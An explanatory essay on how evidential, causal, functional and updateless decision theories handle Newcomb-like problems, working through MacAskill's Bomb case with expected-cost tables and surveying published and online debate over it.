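# How decision theories handle Newcomb-like problems with catastrophic options

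## Newcomb's problem, the rival theories and the catastrophic option

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In most situations, the main theories recommend the same choice. They disagree about Newcomb-like problems, where the outcome of a choice depends partly on a prediction of that choice or on something else correlated with it. The usual examples involve only money. The problems are harder when an option is catastrophic, meaning that in at least one state of the world it brings death or a loss far larger than anything else at stake. In such cases, an agent may die as a result of following a theory faithfully.

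### One box or two

The original problem comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe it roughly as follows in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to leave box A behind. She has since left, and the contents of the boxes will not change. The agent can take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

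| | She expected one-boxing | She expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One argument for taking one box is that nearly everyone who did so received a million, while nearly everyone who took both received a thousand, and the agent can choose which group to join. Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument.

The case for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the money is already in place. In either column of the table, the bottom row is $1,000 better, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who has looked inside box B and can signal which choice would be better for the agent. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows her advice without seeing the signal, and could follow it even if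 she did not exist.

Two-boxers have to explain why one-boxers end up richer. Schwarz compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers but did not get rich by flying business class. The one-boxers could choose between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, and they took the smaller sum. On this view, the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what she expects people to do, not to how they reason, and that anybody can collect the million by predictably taking one box.

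After more than fifty years there is still no consensus. I think this is partly because the friend's advice concerns the best act for someone already facing the boxes, while the track record concerns which kind of chooser ends up with the money.

 

### Expected utility, read in different ways

All the theories in this dispute tell the agent to maximise expected utility. To find the expected utility of an act, list its possible outcomes, give each a number for how much the agent values it (its utility), multiply each number by the outcome's probability if the agent performs the act, and add up the products:

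EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) · U(o)

*An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk when the probability of rain is 20%. Walking without an umbrella is worth 10 if it stays dry and −5 if it rains; walking with one is worth 8 if it stays dry and 2 if it rains. Leaving the umbrella at home is slightly better, with an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, compared with 6.8 for carrying it.

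The trouble is in the little word "if". Each theory reads it differently.

**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** reads it as ordinary conditional probability. Writing x for whatever the agent has observed:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a, x) · U(o)

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. In Newcomb's problem, learning that it had one-boxed would make the agent 99% confident of a full box, so one-boxing scores 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing scores 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, and with these prizes it would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

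**Causal decision theory (CDT)** counts only what the act brings about:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a), x) · U(o)

The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means setting the act to a, updating everything that the act causes, and leaving the rest of the world as it was. The agent asks which act would have the best effects. Since the act does not cause the contents of box B, the probability that the box is full is some fixed number p whatever the agent does. One-boxing has an expected payoff of p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher for every value of p, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

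**Functional decision theory (FDT)** moves the intervention from the act to the rule that produces it. Call this rule the agent's decision function, F, which takes in observations and gives out acts:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) · U(o)

In Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT, the agent asks, "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?" A good predictor has, in effect, already run the same procedure, so she has probably filled box B if the output is "one box" and left it empty if the output is "both". Like EDT, FDT assigns $990,000 to taking one box and $11,000 to taking both, so it also recommends one box.

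The position of x in the formulas will matter a great deal later. EDT and CDT agents use an observation to update their probabilities. In FDT, the observation is an input to the decision function and only determines which of the function's outputs the agent is now choosing. This difference has no effect in Newcomb's problem, because the agent sees nothing informative before choosing.

### Two calculators

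Two systems are subjunctively dependent when their behaviour depends on the same function, so that both would behave differently if its output differed. This is how an agent's decision function can be related to a prediction made yesterday. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too. No signal passes between them, but they agree because they compute the same sum, and if that sum came to something else, both displays would differ. A faulty calculator or an imperfect predictor weakens the dependence without removing it.

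Correlation alone does not qualify. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

This is also where FDT differs from EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. EDT appears to recommend abstaining, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. CDT recommends smoking, and so does FDT, since a lesion does not compute anyone's decision function. However, some defenders of EDT argue that an agent who notices its own urge to smoke already has that evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise philosophers to abandon the case as confused.

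An FDT agent compares what would happen if its decision function gave different outputs. Logic fixes the function's output, so all but one of these suppositions are impossible. Supposing that a fixed computation gave an output it does not in fact give is called a logical counterfactual, and nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to reason with one. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that in mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares concede the gap but note that mathematicians routinely reason about unproved claims, including false ones.

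William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) argues that there is no fact about whether a predictor and an agent run the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign wherever ours prints none, and no sign where ours prints a minus. It might compute the negative of each sum, or it might compute the same sums as ours for people who use the sign to mean "positive". MacAskill thinks that nothing in the machinery determines which. The standard examples avoid this problem by stipulating that the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, which is enough to work through an example but does not answer his objection.

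### Judging an act and judging a policy

In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. The agent sees that both are full.

EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes here, because the agent already knows that the million is there. Taking both yields $1,001,000, and taking one yields $1,000,000. FDT still recommends taking one box. If the agent's decision function returned "take both" on seeing a full box, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left box B empty. If an agent who sees an empty box B takes the $1,000, the expected payoff is $990,010 for a policy of leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full and $11,000 for a policy of taking it.

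One of the two calculations evaluates an act after the observation has ruled out some possibilities. The other evaluates a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation, from the point before the observation, when those possibilities still count.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, makes the policy the official object of choice. In the version that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out formally, the agent scores every available policy f over complete histories of the world, h:

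EU(f) = Σ P(h if the agent follows f) · U(h)

The probabilities are those the agent held before observing anything in the case. The agent finds the policy with the highest score, then looks up what that policy prescribes for what it has observed, without recalculating the scores. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they too prefer to formulate FDT over policies, though it makes no difference to the examples in their paper.

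Wei Dai (2009) used counterfactual mugging to introduce his approach in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she pays the agent $10,000 if she predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss. Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs the agent $100 and gains nothing. UDT still recommends paying. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* observes that agents following CDT or EDT would refuse at this point, though they would have agreed to the arrangement if asked beforehand.

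Defenders of CDT can accept that policies matter. As Yudkowsky (2010) stresses in *Timeless Decision Theory*, an agent who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor has a good causal reason to bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor makes her prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but not to one-box. The disagreement is over whether the merits of a policy carry over to each act it prescribes, including an act that the agent can see will leave it worse off.

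### Where the theories come from

Nozick presented the puzzle in 1969 as a conflict between two plausible principles, maximising expected utility and choosing the dominant option. He calculated expected utility using conditional probabilities, as EDT does. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested instead using the probabilities of statements such as "if I took one box, there would be a million in it". Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) developed this idea and distinguished causal from evidential decision theory. FDT and UDT developed mostly outside universities, on the discussion site LessWrong. People there were already discussing Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, when Dai proposed UDT in August 2009 as an answer to how an AI with access to its own source code should choose. Yudkowsky had not yet published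 his theory, and his paper on it is dated 2010. His 2017 paper with Soares gave FDT its name and standard statement. Academic decision theorists had published little about FDT when MacAskill wrote his critique.

### When an outcome is death

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the predictor's mistakes do little harm. One time in a hundred, a one-boxer opens an empty box. This lowers the expected winnings by $10,000 but doesn't change what any of the rival theories recommends, and the unlucky agent is no poorer than before.

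Suppose instead that a mistake is fatal. The calculation then needs a value of survival, V, the sum of money that the agent treats as equal to its life. Let V be $10 million, and let ε be the error rate, the probability that the predictor is wrong about the agent. An option that saves $1,000 but kills the agent whenever the predictor errs has an expected cost of ε × $10 million. At an error rate of 1%, that is $100,000, a hundred times the saving. The option breaks even only when ε falls to 1 in 10,000. V must be finite, because an infinite loss would outweigh everything else in the calculation at any error rate above zero.

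A catastrophe can also depend on a prediction. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert and a driver offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000, payable on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, an agent following CDT or EDT would gain nothing by paying. It knows this in advance, so it cannot honestly promise to pay and is probably left in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, so it probably gets the lift and lives. Yudkowsky and Soares price death at $1 million. With V at $10 million, the expected loss is $100,990 for an agent who would pay and $9.9 million for one who would not.

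The hitchhiker case supports judging policies, since the agent who follows the better policy loses $1,000 but keeps its life. MacAskill devised a case, Bomb, in which following the better policy instead saves the agent money and kills it. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to see which box it would choose. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left; if she predicted Left, she left that box empty. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She also left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so reputation and future dealings don't matter.

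Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left seems to save $100 at almost no risk, but once the boxes are open, following it means taking the box with the bomb. MacAskill holds that FDT still recommends Left while CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100, though he doesn't specify some details, such as whether the simulated agent also saw a bomb and a note.

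## Stating the case precisely enough to apply a theory

Readers who accept FDT have disagreed about what it recommends in Bomb. Much of the disagreement comes from details the story doesn't specify. Four matter most: what the predictor's simulation sees, when she leaves a note and whether it is true, whether she forecasts what the agent will do or what it would do in a situation that may never arise, and what connects her prediction to the agent's choice. It helps to settle them in that order.

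### What the simulation sees

The predictor runs a simulation of the agent to see which box it takes, so she has to decide what the simulated Left box contains. Wei Dai noticed in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that MacAskill doesn't specify what it contains.

Suppose the simulated box is empty. Taking Left then saves $100 and does no harm, so the simulated agent takes Left, and the predictor leaves the real box empty. If the real agent nevertheless finds a bomb, the predictor has made her one-in-a-trillion-trillion error. The real agent's response to the bomb did not influence the prediction, because the simulated agent never saw a bomb.

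In this version, UDT recommends Right. Two policies can both choose Left when the box is empty but differ when there is a bomb. With ε at 10⁻²⁴ and V at $10 million, choosing Left even when there is a bomb has an expected loss of 10⁻²⁴ × $10,000,000, or $10⁻¹⁷. Switching to Right when there is a bomb has an expected loss of 10⁻²⁴ × $100, or $10⁻²², which is 100,000 times smaller. CDT and EDT also recommend Right, so the three theories agree.

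If the simulated box contains a bomb, the predictor observes how the agent reacts to one. An agent that would take Left anyway almost always finds the real box empty and pays nothing, while an agent that would take Right almost always finds a bomb and pays $100. A policy of taking Left therefore has an advantage in this version of the case, which is the version under dispute.

The simulated agent also has to see everything else that could affect the choice, including the note and the $100 charge. If an agent could tell the simulated room from the real one, it could take Left in the simulation and Right in reality, and the predictor would not be accurate.

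### Notes, and agents that defy them

The post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT's recommendation of Left. In the comments, a reader works through whether MacAskill's predictor would have left a note if she had predicted Left, and whether her notes are always true.

The agent might observe no note, a note reporting a prediction of Left, or a note reporting a prediction of Right. A policy picks one of the two boxes for each observation, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. If notes were impossible and the boxes were closed, there would be only two policies, "take Left" and "take Right". The commenter complains that MacAskill took FDT's answer to that simpler problem and applied it to a problem with a note.

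Assume that the predictor always leaves a true note. The agent's response to finding no note then makes no difference, so the eight policies fall into four pairs.

| On reading "I predicted Left" | On reading "I predicted Right" | Which prediction would come true? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Left | Takes Left | Left |
| Takes Right | Takes Right | Right |
| Takes Left | Takes Right | Either |
| Takes Right | Takes Left | Neither |

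The agent in the bottom row takes Right if the predictor announces Left, and Left if she announces Right. However skilled she is, announcing her prediction to this agent makes it false. She therefore can't be highly accurate about every possible agent while always leaving truthful notes.

The commenter defines pN as the probability that the predictor leaves a note, and pT as the probability that a note is true. The contrary agent falsifies the prediction behind every true note, so the predictor's error rate for that agent is at least pN × pT. Her error rate can stay at or below 10⁻²⁴ for all agents only if pN × pT is at most 10⁻²⁴. A predictor whose notes are always true could therefore leave one at most once in a trillion trillion cases.

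An agent that obeys every note causes a different problem. Either prediction would come true, so the story doesn't settle which one she makes.

Removing the note wouldn't help, since the boxes in Bomb are open. An agent that sees a bomb knows that the predictor predicted Right, and an agent that sees an empty box knows that she predicted Left. The agent can therefore learn the prediction from the box, just as it could from a truthful note that is always there, and a contrary agent can then do the opposite.

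The commenter then argues that FDT would almost always recommend Right to an agent that reads a note saying Right was predicted. I don't think this follows, because the commenter treats pT as the chance that the particular note the agent reads is true. Suppose that one note in a million is false and that the agent takes Left whatever the note says. The predictor expects Right from such an agent only once in 10²⁴ cases, so among notes saying Right was predicted, false ones outnumber true ones by about 10¹⁸ to 1. If the agent couldn't see into the box, it should conclude that the note was false and the box was empty. Even EDT would then recommend Left, at an expected cost of about $10⁻¹¹. MacAskill's case therefore works only if the bomb is in plain view or the note is never false.

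### What will happen and what would happen

In the original Newcomb problem, the predictor forecasts a choice that the agent goes on to make. Parfit's driver forecasts what the agent would do if it reached the city, and when he leaves an agent in the desert, he never finds out whether he was right. The predictors in the transparent-box problem and in counterfactual mugging also forecast what the agent would do in situations that may never arise.

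The note in Bomb makes sense only if the forecast is hypothetical. Suppose the predictor forecasts the agent's actual choice by simulating the room exactly as it will be. She must then decide whether the room contains a note, and write any note, before she runs the simulation. But she uses the simulation's result to decide whether to plant the bomb, and a note written beforehand can't report that result. Another reader of MacAskill's critique describes the same circularity, in which the predictor must know what the agent will see in order to predict its choice, but what it will see depends on her prediction.

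She can avoid this circularity by choosing in advance which situation to simulate. She simulates the agent facing a bomb in Left and a note that reports a prediction of Right. If the simulated agent takes Right, she puts the bomb and the note in the real room. If it takes Left, she puts in neither.

The contrary agent is no longer a problem. In the simulation, the agent reads the predictor's forecast of Right and takes Left. The predictor correctly concludes that it would take Left in that situation, so she never creates the situation and her conclusion is never tested.

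One commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* gives opposite advice depending on what the note means. If it means that the agent would take Right whatever note it saw, the commenter says that an agent inclined to take Left has evidence that the predictor is malfunctioning and should take Right. If it means that the agent would take Right when told that Left contains a bomb, the commenter recommends Left, because the predictor was forecasting the agent's response to this note.

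*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by restating the case as Bomb*. The boxes are transparent, and the predictor forecast what the agent would do in "exactly this situation", with a bomb visible in Left. The predictor's failure rate of one in a trillion trillion applies to this situation specifically. This version also drops the simulation as unnecessary and replaces the $100 charge with a harmless glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up.

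Even so, the error rate ε has to be defined as the probability, before the agent enters the room, that the simulation's choice differs from the choice the agent would make on seeing the bomb. Out of every 10²⁴ agents that would take Left, about one finds a bomb. The error rate can't be the failure rate among agents that see the bomb and take Left, because the predictor was wrong about all of them.

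Abram Demski, who works on UDT and related theories, argues in his comments on MacAskill's critique that anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to be in it. He calls this the problem's "construction", and it supplies the probabilities of all the situations the agent might have faced. Suppose we were told only that Left contains a bomb and that Right costs $100. CDT and EDT would treat this as the same problem as Bomb, because the agent already knows what each box holds, but FDT would not, because nothing in this version links the agent's choice to whether the bomb is there.

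Demski's rule suits his side of the argument because it retains possibilities that the agent's observations have ruled out. MacAskill can still accept the rule, because specifying how the bomb got there doesn't commit anyone to giving weight to the possibilities in which there is no bomb.

### Simulation, gene or nationality

For FDT, a prediction matters to the choice only if it depends on the agent's decision function. A prediction from a faithful simulation clearly does. A prediction deduced from a close examination of the agent's brain probably does too, because the deduction would follow the same function.

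Suppose instead that the predictor tested the agent for a gene. Almost everyone who would take Left on seeing a bomb carries the gene, almost nobody else does, and her error rate is still 10⁻²⁴. The agent would have had the same genes even if its decision function had produced a different output. FDT, as usually understood, therefore treats the bomb as fixed and recommends paying the $100. Its recommendation has changed because the predictor used a different method, even though the agent sees the same bomb and her accuracy is the same.

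MacAskill thinks that this dependence on method undermines FDT in many cases besides Bomb. A predictor in Newcomb's problem might rely on knowing that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She might know how the agent chose in the past, or have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour. Most ways of predicting a choice don't involve running or representing the agent's algorithm. FDT would therefore recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason for accepting FDT.

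Demski has some sympathy with this. He thinks existing formal models of FDT two-box too often, and he looks to a better account of logical counterfactuals to fix this. But he doubts that one-boxing is right against a predictor who uses such weak methods. If she knows only that the agent is Scottish, she will predict one-boxing even if the agent takes both boxes.

Nationality could still carry some subjunctive dependence. Demski imagines that a tenth of Scots read a particular fairy tale as children and that this is connected with why they two-box. If one of them supposes that her decision procedure recommends one-boxing, perhaps she should suppose that the others one-box too. This might slightly change what the predictor expects of Scots, though perhaps not enough to affect what she does.

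MacAskill anticipates the reply that two-boxing is correct in these cases, and answers that the argument for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. This is a fair point against anyone who relies on the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. If the predictor bases its predictions on nationality, and most Scots one-box while most of the English two-box, then one-boxers will be richer on average. A defender of FDT who recommends two-boxing here has to say that being richer on average isn't enough, because what matters is whether the prediction would have been different if the agent's decision function had given a different output.

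### Abrupt changes of recommendation

MacAskill also objects that a small physical difference can reverse FDT's recommendation. Suppose that some physical condition, like the lesion in the smoking case, makes people likely to one-box and also causes money to appear in box B. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. Now suppose instead that a person examines the agent for the condition and puts money in box B if they find it. MacAskill presumes that defenders of FDT would now recommend one-boxing, because someone is making a prediction. He then imagines a long series of cases between these two, in which the condition gradually becomes more like a predictor. Somewhere along the series, a tiny change must switch the recommendation from two-boxing to one-boxing.

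Demski replies that every theory of this kind has switching points, where a slight change in the case changes which act the theory recommends. If one act has an expected value of 0.999 and another has an expected value of 1, a slight change can reverse their order. CDT also has switching points. If a coin determines which of two causal structures is in place, and the coin's bias changes gradually, CDT's recommendation will at some point jump from one act to the other. Another commenter compares this to choosing between two hotels while the price of the more expensive one slowly falls.

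These comparisons answer only part of the objection. At the point where a traveller switches hotels, the two are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. In Newcomb's problem, according to FDT, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing if the prediction depends on the agent's decision function, and $1,000 less if it doesn't. If dependence is all or nothing, a tiny physical change can therefore shift the advantage by $980,000, whereas if dependence comes in degrees, the advantage changes smoothly and only the recommendation changes abruptly. Demski's reply therefore works best with a graded notion of dependence, which FDT doesn't yet have.

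### Which algorithm is running?

MacAskill uses the example of a foreign calculator, which reverses the use of the minus sign, to argue that there is no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. The difficulty gets worse on most philosophical accounts of physical computation, on which a system runs an algorithm if its physical states can be matched with the algorithm's states. There are usually many ways to match them, so one system runs many algorithms at once. MacAskill imagines that some part of the US economy happens to match the agent's decision algorithm. When the agent supposes that its algorithm gives a different output, it would also have to suppose that the economy is different, even though the economy has nothing to do with the choice.

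The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, extends the objection to predictors that run an algorithm similar to the agent's rather than the same one, as most real predictors would. Applying FDT then requires knowing what the similar algorithm would have produced in a logically impossible world where the agent's algorithm produced a different output from its actual one. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that question can't have an answer.

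If statistical correlation were the answer, FDT would have to count correlation with a gene or a lesion, just as EDT does. Counting only correlations with other algorithms wouldn't solve the problem. For example, a program could check people for the smoking lesion, harm the health of those who have it, and make them more likely to smoke. The program's output would then correlate with smoking, so FDT would still recommend abstaining.

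Demski accepts that the problem is serious, but points to simplified models in which the relevant possibilities are well defined. One of them, modal UDT, uses the logic of mathematical provability to define which outcomes the agent should treat as possible. He also argues that anyone who thinks consciousness depends on computation needs there to be a fact about which computation a physical system is running. If he is right, the problem isn't unique to FDT, but it remains unsolved.

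A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post suggests a less ambitious test, which asks whether knowing one system's output would help the agent work out the other's. By this test, the foreign calculator computes the same thing as an ordinary one. The commenter imagines twins playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One twin's program is written in a language that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters. The other twin can prove that translating between the languages never changes a program's behaviour, so it can infer what its twin will do from what it does itself, without relying on statistical correlation.

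### A pragmatic procedure

A variant from July 2026, pragmatic FDT, develops this idea into a procedure. It doesn't try to say when two algorithms are really the same. The agent looks for correspondences that it can find, check and make use of, in four steps:

1. Work out which act CDT recommends and what its expected utility is.
2. Search for parts of the world that probably correspond to the agent's own decision process.
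3. For each possible correspondence, find the policy that would be best if choosing it also fixed the behaviour of the corresponding system. Weight the result by the probability that the correspondence is real. For the remaining probability, assume that the world takes no notice of the policy.
4. Adopt the policy with the highest expected utility if it beats the act from step 1. Otherwise, follow CDT.

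"Correspondence" has a precise meaning here. Let f be the function that the agent computes and g the function that the other system computes. They correspond if there is a reversible translation s of inputs and a reversible translation t of outputs such that

g(s(x)) = t(f(x))

for every relevant input x. For the two calculators, s leaves the sum unchanged and t reverses the sign. The ordinary calculator displays 7336, the foreign one displays −7336, and each result can be read off the other. It no longer matters what the minus sign "really" means. The US economy drops out too, unless someone finds a correspondence between it and the agent's reasoning that the agent could put to use.

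The evidence for a correspondence can be ordinary. Two copies of a program on different machines will normally agree unless a hardware fault or memory limit interferes. Two sorting programs may work in very different ways and still return the same list. If the agent can't inspect the other system, it can test a wide range of inputs and look for one on which the two disagree. It can also run randomised trials of a predictor to find out whether she tracks people's decisions or something merely correlated with them.

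Pragmatic FDT recommends one-boxing when the predictor runs a good simulation and two-boxing when she tests for a gene. It usually recommends two-boxing against a shrewd human who relies on instinct. An agent clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation would take one box in the simulation and both boxes in reality, so the recommendation changes back to two-boxing for such an agent. Pragmatic FDT allows its recommendation to change in these ways.

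The weighting in step 3 has different consequences in ordinary and catastrophic cases. Let q be the probability that the agent's decision and the prediction really correspond, and ignore the predictor's other errors. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing gains q × $1,000,000 through the prediction and gives up $1,000, so it is worth doing whenever q is above 0.1%.

In Bomb, if there is no correspondence, the bomb the agent sees is there whatever the agent's policy is. A policy of taking Left then has an expected loss of (1 − q) × $10,000,000, against $100 for taking Right. Left is better only if 1 − q is below 1 in 100,000, so the agent must be more than 99.999% sure of the correspondence. Evidence that easily justifies one-boxing can be far too weak to justify taking Left. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* makes a similar point without the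 numbers, saying that even slight uncertainty about how the scenario works makes Left too dangerous.

Pragmatic FDT avoids the question of when two algorithms are the same, but this has drawbacks. Its recommendation depends on which correspondences the agent can discover and verify, so two agents in the same position may properly reach different answers. It also assumes that an agent can carry out the policy it selects. And it gives up the idea that there is always a fact about what a prediction depends on, whether or not anyone can check it. MacAskill's objection is serious for a theory meant to define rational choice, but it matters less for a procedure meant to help an agent with limited knowledge.

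### Bomb with the details filled in

The same checklist applies to any Newcomb-like problem. For Bomb, the answers below grant FDT the strongest link between prediction and choice and assume the agent is certain that the bomb is there.

| Question | Answer for Bomb |
|---|---|
| What does the simulation see? | Everything the real agent would see: a bomb in Left, the $100 charge for Right, and a note saying that the predictor expected Right |
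| When does the predictor leave a note, and is it true? | She leaves it with the bomb whenever she predicts Right, and never otherwise. It always reports her prediction truthfully, even when the prediction is wrong |
| What does she forecast? | Which box the agent would take on seeing the bomb and the note, whether or not it ever sees them |
| What connects prediction and choice? | The simulation runs the agent's own decision function on the same observations |
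| What is the error rate? | ε = 1 in 10²⁴: the probability that the simulation's choice differs from the choice the agent would make on seeing the bomb and the note. It is the same for agents that would take Left and agents that would take Right |
| What happens if she predicts Left? | There is no bomb and no note, and the agent takes the empty Left box for free |
| What is at stake? | $100 for taking Right, and death, valued at $10 million, for taking Left with the bomb inside |
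| What does the agent know? | All of the above, with certainty. It also knows that it will never face another predictor |

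## Working out what each theory recommends

With the details of Bomb settled, we can calculate what each theory recommends. We count losses in dollars, so the best option is the one with the lowest expected cost. We set the cost of death, V, at $10 million.

### Bomb with the boxes open

An agent that follows CDT or EDT sees the bomb in Left, assigns it probability 1, and then only has to compare two acts.

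| Act | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | The bomb goes off | $10,000,000 |
| Take Right | The agent pays and lives | $100 |

Both theories recommend Right. The predictor's error rate doesn't enter the calculation, and the exact value of V doesn't matter as long as it is above $100. If Right cost $9 million, both theories would still recommend it.

Under EDT, the agent should not take Left, even though agents that would take Left almost always find it empty, because this agent has already seen the bomb there. If it learned that it was about to take Left, it would conclude that the predictor had made a mistake, and the bomb would still be there.

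If the boxes are closed and the note is removed, EDT recommends Left. An agent that learned it had chosen Left would be almost certain that Left was empty, so the expected cost of Left would be only $10⁻¹⁷. Being able to see therefore costs an EDT agent $100. Yudkowsky and Soares object to EDT on similar grounds in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, where an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. In Bomb, it would pay up to $100 for one if the predictor knew about the blindfold and simulated a blindfolded agent.

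When the boxes are closed, CDT's recommendation depends on what the agent expects to do. An agent that is sure it will take Left expects the predictor to have foreseen this and put no bomb in Left, so CDT recommends Left, which saves $100. An agent that is sure it will take Right expects a bomb in Left, so CDT recommends Right.

The same thing can happen with open boxes if the agent can't tell whether it is the real agent or the predictor's simulation. One commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that an agent in this position is almost certainly the simulation and should take Left. Suppose the agent cares what happens to the real agent, and let s be the probability that it is the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking Left causes the predictor to leave the real agent's Left box empty. The expected cost of Left is then (1 − s) × $10,000,000, and the expected cost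 of Right is at least $100, so even CDT recommends Left once s is above about 99.999%.

The value of s depends on which box the agent would take. If it would take Left, its simulation always faces a bomb while the real agent almost never does, so s is very close to 1. If it would take Right, both face a bomb, so s is about one half. CDT again supports whichever choice the agent already expects to make. Wei Dai points out in the same discussion that a purely selfish agent may as well take Right, because if it is the simulation, nothing it does matters to it. MacAskill avoids these complications by stipulating that whoever takes Left will certainly burn. This stipulation is easier to accept if the predictor works from a description of the agent and never runs a conscious copy.

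### Bomb as a choice of policy

Under FDT and UDT, the agent chooses what its decision function should return on seeing a bomb, using the probabilities that held before it looked. At that point, the contents of Left were unknown and the predictor's error rate was 10⁻²⁴. If the agent finds Left empty, it takes Left for free, whatever it would do on seeing a bomb.

| Policy on seeing a bomb | Predictor is right (probability 1 − ε) | Predictor is wrong (probability ε) | Expected cost |
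|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Left is empty: $0 | Left has a bomb and the agent dies: V | ε × V |
| Take Right | Left has a bomb and the agent pays: $100 | Left is empty: $0 | (1 − ε) × $100 |

Left is the better policy when

ε × V < (1 − ε) × $100

which means that ε must be below 100 / (V + 100). For any realistic V this is almost exactly 100 / V. With V at $10 million, the threshold is 1 in 100,000.

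| Error rate | Expected cost of Left | Expected cost of Right | FDT and UDT recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $99 | Right |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $99.99 | Right |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | just under $100 | Right, by a fraction of a cent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | just under $100 | Left |
| 1 in 10²⁴ | $10⁻¹⁷ | just under $100 | Left |

The first row is for the predictor from the ordinary Newcomb problem, who is right 99% of the time. FDT recommends one-boxing against her, but it would recommend paying the $100 if she had set up Bomb. It recommends Left in MacAskill's case only because his predictor is extraordinarily accurate.

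At that accuracy, the value placed on survival hardly affects the recommendation. The two policies would cost the same only if V were $100 / 10⁻²⁴, or $10²⁶. *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate 1* gives the same threshold, saying that Left is correct unless the agent values its life at more than "$100 trillion trillion". The blogger Heighn defends the recommendation of Left in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) and says in the comments that he would stand by it even if he valued his life at $10 trillion. At that value, the expected cost of Left would be $10⁻¹¹, a billionth of a cent.

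If 10²⁴ agents go through the experiment with the policy of taking Left, about one of them burns to death and the rest pay nothing. If they all have the policy of taking Right, nobody dies and they pay a total of $10²⁶.

These figures base V on what an agent would pay to remove a small risk of death. An agent that would pay at most $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death has a V of $10 million, but it may still refuse to die for $10 million in cash. This difference matters little for CDT and EDT, because both compare certain death with a $100 fee, and their recommendations stay the same no matter how much larger V is.

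One reader of MacAskill's critique suspects that the tiny probability is distorting people's judgement. He imagines a button that pays $100 but carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. He thinks most people wouldn't press it, although no predictor is involved and every theory here recommends doing so. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and, if necessary, making the predictor less accurate.

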